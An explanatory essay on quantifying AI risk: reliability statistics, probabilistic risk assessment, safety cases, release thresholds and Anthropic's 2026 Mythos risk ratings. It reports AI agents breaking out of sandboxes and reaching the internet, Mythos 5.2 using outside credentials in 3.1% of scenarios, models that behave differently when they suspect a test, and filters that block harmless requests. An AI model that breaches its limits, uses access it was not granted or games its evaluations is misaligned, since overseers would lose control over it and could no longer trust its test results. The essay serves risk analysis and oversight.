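Software engineers once hoped to get extreme reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million executions. The majority output is wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the chance of this is about three in a trillion per execution, or roughly one in 93 million per hour for a program that runs once a second. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

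At such low failure rates, running the versions side by side produces too few joint failures to show whether they fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is more than 300 times as often as independence predicts. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of producing no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly take that result as proof of independence.

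The evidence is against independence where failures are frequent enough to count. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can disprove independence for unreliable systems but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones. Different versions may still be worth having, but an engineer can't reliably estimate how often they will fail together by multiplying their failure rates.

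### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment combines hazard analysis, fault trees and event trees into estimates of how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned it into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors work through it in five steps:

1. Choose one aspect of the system or its surroundings from a structured list. The list covers the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society or nature it could affect.
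2. Write scenarios in which that aspect leads to harm, tracing the chain of events forwards, backwards or both.
3. Rate the severity of each scenario from 1 to 6.
4. Rate its likelihood over a stated period, such as a year, from 0 to 8.
5. Look up the resulting risk level, from 0 to 9, in a table.

The list of aspects helps assessors find risks beyond those that everyone already discusses. For each aspect, assessors imagine the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold everything else constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from skill as well as from error, since a system that plans well but ignores side effects could carry out a dangerous plan competently. More thorough versions also examine pairs of aspects, because access to a company's network may be harmless until the system also knows how to attack it.

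Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for severity and likelihood because they consider exact probabilities for unprecedented events falsely precise. Severity level 1 starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and level 6 starts at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. Likelihood level 8 means a chance of at least one in 10, and the threshold falls tenfold with each level, to one in 100 million at level 1. Level 0 covers chances below one in a trillion, so chances between one in a trillion and one in 100 million have no level.

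The two invented systems from the start can serve as a test. System A fails once in 1,000 uses at a cost of $1,000, and System B fails once in 10 million uses at a cost of $10 billion. If people use each system a million times during the year, A causes about $1 million of damage, which is too little to reach severity 1. B has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once, which is likelihood 7, and a $10 billion failure is severity 3, so B's risk level in the table is 6. The assessment therefore ranks B as more dangerous, whereas a tester who ran each system 1,000 times would probably prefer B. However, B's failure rate is given in this example, and a real assessor would have to estimate it.

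The main output is a report card showing the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. Assessors also produce a count of scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of their evidence and assumptions. Reporting the highest level keeps a serious scenario from being hidden by an average, but it doesn't show how risks add up. If ten independent scenarios each have a one-in-100 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%, but the card would show the same level for all ten as for one.

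Wisakanto and colleagues published an early version of the procedure as a spreadsheet, which users had only begun to test. They present it as groundwork for later applications. Their paper is better evidence that the procedure is workable than that its ratings are accurate.

### An application to cyberattacks

In December 2025, a team at the nonprofit SaferAI published estimates that depend on how well real AI models perform. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind,

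annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reviews by security specialists. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. The experts estimated each step's chance of success assuming the previous step had succeeded, which avoids treating the steps as independent.

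Small effects can multiply in such a calculation. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, annual damage would rise fivefold. Errors multiply too, so an expert who estimated every factor at twice its true value would estimate the damage at 16 times its true value.

With the best AI scores available in October 2025, estimated damage was higher than it would be without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed to the increase, and the estimates did not consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, partly because neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which some of the attacks depend on. The benchmark scores came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, so the estimates predate the much stronger models of 2026.

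Cybercrime suits risk analysis unusually well because it is common and leaves records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling and of uncertainty estimates among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

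### How accurate are the experts?

Murray and colleagues had to rely on expert judgement because few records show what AI adds to an attack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each expert privately gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and made a second set of private estimates. This structure lets people learn from one another without simply deferring to the most confident speaker. It is also slow, since one ransomware scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert. The human panel covered only that one of the nine scenarios.

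The result also depends on how analysts combine the experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 50% chance. Averaging the experts first gives 30% for each step and 9% for both. Multiplying each expert's own answers first gives 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Murray and colleagues keep each expert's answers together because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

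The study measured how much the experts agreed, not how accurate they were. They agreed more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. The researchers also checked whether experts whose guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts barely did this. One expert estimated that a risk factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

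For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five experts, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison with the human panel was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was more accurate. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they describe.

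No one has checked expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, since the catastrophes haven't happened. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought skilled general forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to technical questions about AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a failure that was recent and prominent. A panel that met just after the Hugging Face incident might well have made this mistake.

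### Safety cases

A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely it is. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something people can check. For example, a developer might argue that a model won't make cyberattacks much more damaging because it lacks certain skills, its safeguards block most harmful requests, and staff will notice and stop the rest. Benchmarks would support the first claim, red-teaming the second, and records of past incidents the third.

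This makes it possible to use different kinds of evidence without converting them all into one score. The same evidence can also be used in a risk assessment. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor would consider how closely the red team's conditions resembled the misuse scenario, then use the result as partial evidence for one step in that scenario.

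Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Barrett and colleagues that combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards work to estimate overall risk. Its example concerns safeguards on a model that customers reach through an API, an interface the developer controls. Murray and colleagues see two difficulties with putting numbers into safety cases. High confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every smaller claim, and simple ways of combining arguments often assume the arguments are independent.

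If a main claim needs ten smaller claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, assuming they are independent makes little difference. The main claim has a 90.4% chance of being true if they are independent and at least a 90% chance however they are related. The assumption matters much more when a developer offers two separate arguments for the same claim. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. For example, two arguments about safeguards could easily both assume that attackers will be no more persistent than the red team.

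Wisakanto and colleagues object that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may choose a convenient setting that is narrower than the one where people will use it. Outside criticism could expose this, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, found that none of the work it cites on alignment safety cases had gone through formal peer review. It suggests this is likely because of the field's short deadlines.

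### Limits on where a system may operate

A narrow setting is legitimate if the developer enforces it. Engineers of driverless vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle may drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The vehicle must then detect when it has left those conditions and respond safely, such as by stopping.

The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *u* of use falls outside the tested conditions, the system always fails there, and a detector catches a share *d* of those cases and prevents the harm. The remaining contribution to the failure rate is

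*u* × (1 − *d*)

If 1% of use is outside the limits and the detector catches 99% of it, its contribution to the risk falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. To reach one in a million, the detector could miss only one in 10,000 uses outside the limits. Measuring the miss rate brings back the original problem, because testers would need a representative sample of those uses, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

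Operating limits work best when a simple instrument can check them. A speedometer can check a train's speed, and an office can restrict a software agent to one folder. But no instrument can measure whether a medical question is of a familiar kind, and a general-purpose chatbot accepts questions of every kind. There may also be no safe response when a system reaches a limit. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may do more damage than one that finishes.

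A capable agent may also break the limit, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet. A fault tree for such a system has to include the agent's own actions among the ways a safeguard can fail. An analyst who assumed a fixed failure rate for the safeguard would underestimate the risk, because an agent can keep trying until something works.

### Judgement and missing hazards

The main objection to all these methods is that the numbers come from judgement and the list of hazards may be incomplete. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern from their workshop. Because analysts can model only a fraction of the possible scenarios, many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk.

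The scenarios that a risk analysis omits can carry more risk than all the scenarios it lists. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and there is a 5% chance that the analysts overlooked a route with a probability of one in 1,000. That possible omission adds a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe, 50 times the listed total. Refining the estimates for the listed scenarios would make almost no difference, but a second team that started from a different list of harms might help much more.

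Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, considering them infeasible and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. If a calculation leaves little reason for confidence in a system, they count that as a benefit of the method.

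Explicit numbers are also easier to challenge. Yu and colleagues weight Claude 3 Haiku's benchmark results by real use and estimate that it complies with requests involving violence and extremism in about 1.15% of all queries. But they also report that it refuses 80.6% of these requests, which make up 0.79% of queries. Those figures give a rate of only 0.15% (19.4% of 0.79%). Readers could not have found this discrepancy if the paper had only called the risk "moderate". Analysts can also check numerical predictions against what happens. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, analysts know they have to review the model.

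This reply is convincing for errors in what an analyst wrote down, but the methods offer little protection against a hazard that nobody listed. An analyst can still vary each assumption to see which ones change the result. Jackson and colleagues also consider it useful when several differently built risk models agree that one safeguard prevents more harm than another, even if the models disagree about the total harm. A claim that the total is below some very small number is much harder to support, because it requires both a complete list of hazards and accurate estimates.

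Adding other kinds of evidence helps, but often not enough. Littlewood and Strigini examined statistical testing, reliability growth, redundant designs and good engineering practice. They found that combining these supported stronger claims than any one alone, but still fell short of what some real applications required, often by several orders of magnitude. In 2011, they thought this was still true, and some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the limit for a newer reactor design proposed in Britain was once in a billion.

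Sizewell B also shows how much such claims depend on shared causes. If one part of its protection system only just met its target of one failure in 10,000 demands, the rest could fail in at most one in 1,000 of the cases where that part failed. Testing the two parts separately can't establish this, because it depends on how often they fail together.

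## What may a developer or regulator conclude from test results?

A developer has to decide whether to release a system even when no test can show that its failure rate is low enough. How much evidence it should require depends on how harmful it would be to release an unsafe system or withhold a safe one.

### Setting the threshold

Kaur starts with two costs, that of releasing an unsafe system and that of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. On average, releasing is the cheaper choice if

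chance that the system is unsafe × cost of an unsafe release ≤ chance that it is acceptable × cost of needless delay

Let *L* be the loss from an unsafe release divided by the loss from a needless delay. The developer should release the system only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/*L*. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

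A clean result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so the tests are sufficient if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*L* × prior odds)

With even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. The table shows how many clean tests this takes, again assuming that an unsafe system fails twice as often as an acceptable one. The second row gives Kaur's figures, and the other rows use the same formula.

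| Initial probability that the system is unsafe | Cost ratio | Tests if an unsafe system fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 50% | 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,351 | 13,595 | 136,038 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | 184,193 |

Raising the cost ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of tests needed, but making the failure ten times rarer multiplies that number by ten. Two people who disagree strongly about the costs may therefore still roughly agree on how much testing is enough. For a failure as rare as System B's, one in 10 million uses, meeting the second row's standard would take about 92 million clean tests.

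Someone has to choose the acceptable failure rate, based on the harm a failure would cause, before anyone counts tests, because the formula doesn't determine that rate. In the last column, an "acceptable" system fails 0.005% of the time, which at 2.5 billion prompts a day would mean 125,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were wrong sums, but not if they were fatal drug doses.

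A developer and a regulator may also draw different conclusions from the same results, because the developer bears most of the cost of a delay, while other people may bear most of the cost of an accident. If the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own cost ratio is 10 instead of 100. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would release the system after 4,602 clean tests, when the probability that the system is unsafe is still about 9%. A regulator who counted all the damage would require 9,204 clean tests. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the cost ratio, or at least for the developer to publish the one it used.

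### What a clean result supports

Kaur arranges the possible claims in a ladder, from an upper bound, which any number of clean tests can support, to large shifts in belief, which can take hundreds of thousands. Certification here means that a bad system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. For 520 independent clean tests, the ladder looks like this:

| Claim | What 520 clean tests support | What they don't support |
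|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | The failure rate on inputs like these is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence | A bound of 0.1% |
| Shift in belief | The odds of a 1% failure rate, as opposed to 0.5%, have fallen 14-fold | A similar shift for 0.1% against 0.05%, where the odds fall only 1.3-fold |
| Certification | A system that fails 1% of the time would probably not have passed | The same statement about a system that fails 0.1% of the time, which would pass 59% of the time |

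Whether to release a certified system also depends on how bad an unsafe release would be compared with a delay. After 520 clean tests, someone who started from even odds still sees about a 7% chance that the failure rate is 1%. That is low enough to justify release if an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a delay, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

Testers also need to choose the claim before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer that planned to certify a 0.1% failure rate but ran out of money could present the tests it had completed as a success at 1%. Kaur recommends that developers register the kinds of harm, the target rates and the decision rule in advance. If a failure is too rare for any affordable number of tests to rule out, Kaur recommends that the developer state that clean results cannot certify its absence and name the other evidence the developer relies on.

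### What readers need to know

Kaur proposes a reporting form with 22 fields for each kind of harm. The most important fields cover the unit of testing, the exact counts, the dependence between tests, the detection rate on a positive control, and how closely the tests resemble real use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for incidents like its four accidental break-ins. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

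Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably came from tasks where a break-in was impossible. Among the 141,000 in which Anthropic first thought a model could have reached the internet, the rate was about one in 47,000. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because they cover different sets of transcripts.

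All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside company, so they were not independent. They served as a positive control for the wider search, which found all four. From that result, we can be 95% confident only that the search would find at least 47% of similar incidents. The transcripts also included red-team exercises and training runs, so they are not a sample of what customers do. Readers can identify these limits only because Anthropic published the counts and described the search.

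Developers rarely publish such detail. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests, which appears to be the 2023 Claude 2 result of four prompts in 328. None of the disclosures gave enough information about how the tests depended on one another. Publishing these numbers would take developers little effort, because they already have most of them when they finish testing.

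### Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes to vetted organisations. Anthropic rated the risk that misalignment in the model would lead to catastrophic harm as "low". Its ratings had changed earlier in the year:

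| Month in 2026 | Model | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic admitted errors in training, monitoring and evaluation when it published the April rating in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card (the document that accompanies a release) first gave the risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) later corrected the summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the September change to greater uncertainty after the break-ins. One break-in, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, before the April rating, and Anthropic had not noticed it when it rated the next model's risk as very low.

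Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fullest argument for the current rating, and the November system card updates it. The report resembles a safety case, and one of its eight main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments are offered for this claim, but each supports only a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

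As in any safety case, these arguments together support a stronger conclusion only if they would fail for different reasons. They may fail for the same reason, because misalignment that went unnoticed in earlier models could go unnoticed in the alignment tests in the same way.

For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. It also lists ways the whole assessment could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, might recognise tests more often, or might change suddenly as they get larger. Situation-specific misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These reservations are sensible, and they would remain however many ordinary tests came back clean.

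The most concrete result for Mythos 5.2 comes from a sandbox (a closed computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

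A few dozen independent scenarios would be enough to confirm that the breach rate had fallen from 39% to 3.1%. Distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 96,000 scenarios for each model. The precision of the 3.1% figure also depends on the number of scenarios. Three breaches in 97 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.8%, while 31 breaches in 1,000 would narrow that range to 2.1% to 4.4%.

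More scenarios wouldn't remove the doubt about evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model broke the rules only in sandbox scenarios where it didn't suspect a test, its rate of rule-breaking in those scenarios would be 5.4% if it suspected a test in 43% of all the scenarios, and 78% if it suspected one in 96%. The 43% and 96% come from other tests of Mythos 5.2, so neither rate is an estimate, but the wide gap between the rates supports cheema's complaint about the missing measurement.

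Even a precise sandbox result would be only one input to an estimate of catastrophic risk. A developer or regulator would also need to know how often agents encounter a weak sandbox in real use, how often a breach leads to serious damage, and how often staff would stop it in time. The sandbox result is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in one kind of situation, but it can't show that a catastrophe is improbable.

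METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. This is evidence about the model's capabilities rather than its dispositions. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August argument. The reviewers had only the report to work from and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but can't find a transcript that the developer overlooked. METR's access to transcripts had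 been more useful in August, when Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing them for METR.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he complains about how Anthropic reaches such judgements: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." On biological risk, he wants to know what test result would have led Anthropic to a different rating.

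Any rating expressed only in words can be too vague to guide a release decision. If releasing an unsafe system would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, a developer should release when the probability that the system is unsafe is one in 100,000 but not when it is one in 100. Different readers could call either probability "low".

### What laws and company policies require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes rules in two jurisdictions that rely on developers' own safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and it must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and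 severity of each systemic risk, but accepts estimates in words as well as numbers.

California's SB-53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A company faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may unintentionally encourage vague frameworks, because a promise to keep a failure rate below one in a million is easier to break than a promise to "consider" further safeguards. Neither the code nor SB-53 sets a maximum failure rate like the one for airliners.

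Much therefore depends on what companies promise. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

The frameworks were especially weak in the areas that determine how to interpret a test that finds no problems. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so a company could follow its framework fully and never search for failures its tests don't cover.

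A stronger framework would specify how strong safeguards must be at each level of danger and commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't meet that requirement. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

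These scores measure companies' written commitments, not what companies do, and they reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The reviewers work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author is one of them. Companies have also changed their policies since the review. The missing risk tolerances matter however much weight one gives the scores, because without them outsiders must infer from a company's releases how much risk it accepts.

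### When nobody can demonstrate the required rate

If a system must fail less than once in a billion uses but the evidence only shows that it fails less than once in a million, the developer can withhold it, restrict its use, or release it under a weaker requirement.

The case for withholding a model is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. It is also strong when an older system already does most of the job, since users then lose little by waiting. In other cases they can lose a lot. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for security flaws in the Firefox browser. Without the model, some of those flaws might have stayed open to attackers for longer. Withholding a model also removes less risk than it seems to if the company keeps using it internally, as the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased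 OpenAI model showed.

Restricting how a model is used preserves some of its benefit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards are meant to protect against misuse. When Fable's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Such filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) acknowledged that the company had set Fable 5's filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

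Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 by November, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. A fall in blocked requests could mean fewer false alarms or more dangerous requests missed. To tell which, readers need to know what share of known dangerous requests each version blocks.

Limiting the number of uses lowers the total risk even if the failure rate stays the same. Cutting System B's use from a million to 1,000 a day lowers its expected harm from $1 billion to $1 million a day. A regulator can also match the limit to the evidence. Three million tests without a failure support the claim that the next million uses will contain fewer than one failure on average, so a regulator could permit a million uses and then review the results. If those uses also had no failures, the total of four million would justify about 1.33 million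 more. The limit would grow by a third after each round without a failure, so it would take 28 such rounds to reach 2.5 billion uses, about one day of ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025.

This approach resembles the "recurrent authorization" that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* favours. The paper argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. The approach works only if someone notices the failures and later uses resemble earlier ones. An average of just under one failure is also far too high if that failure would be a catastrophe. To keep the chance of a failure below about 1%, a regulator could permit only 10,000 uses after three million tests without a failure.

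The remaining choice is to openly accept a weaker requirement, which can be right when the benefits are large and the alternative is also dangerous. For example, the target for a medical chatbot may be at most one fatal error in 10 million answers, while tests show only that the rate is at most one in 100,000. The chatbot might still save lives where patients have no doctor. The developer would need to publish both figures, explain who accepted the difference, and tell the people exposed to the risk.

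Openness matters because companies can also weaken their requirements without outsiders noticing. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments less specific or less strict over time without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was sensible. Anthropic was more open in September, when it released Mythos 5.1 at a higher stated risk than Mythos 5 and gave its reason. That decision would be easier to judge if the company had also said how much risk would have led it to withhold the model.
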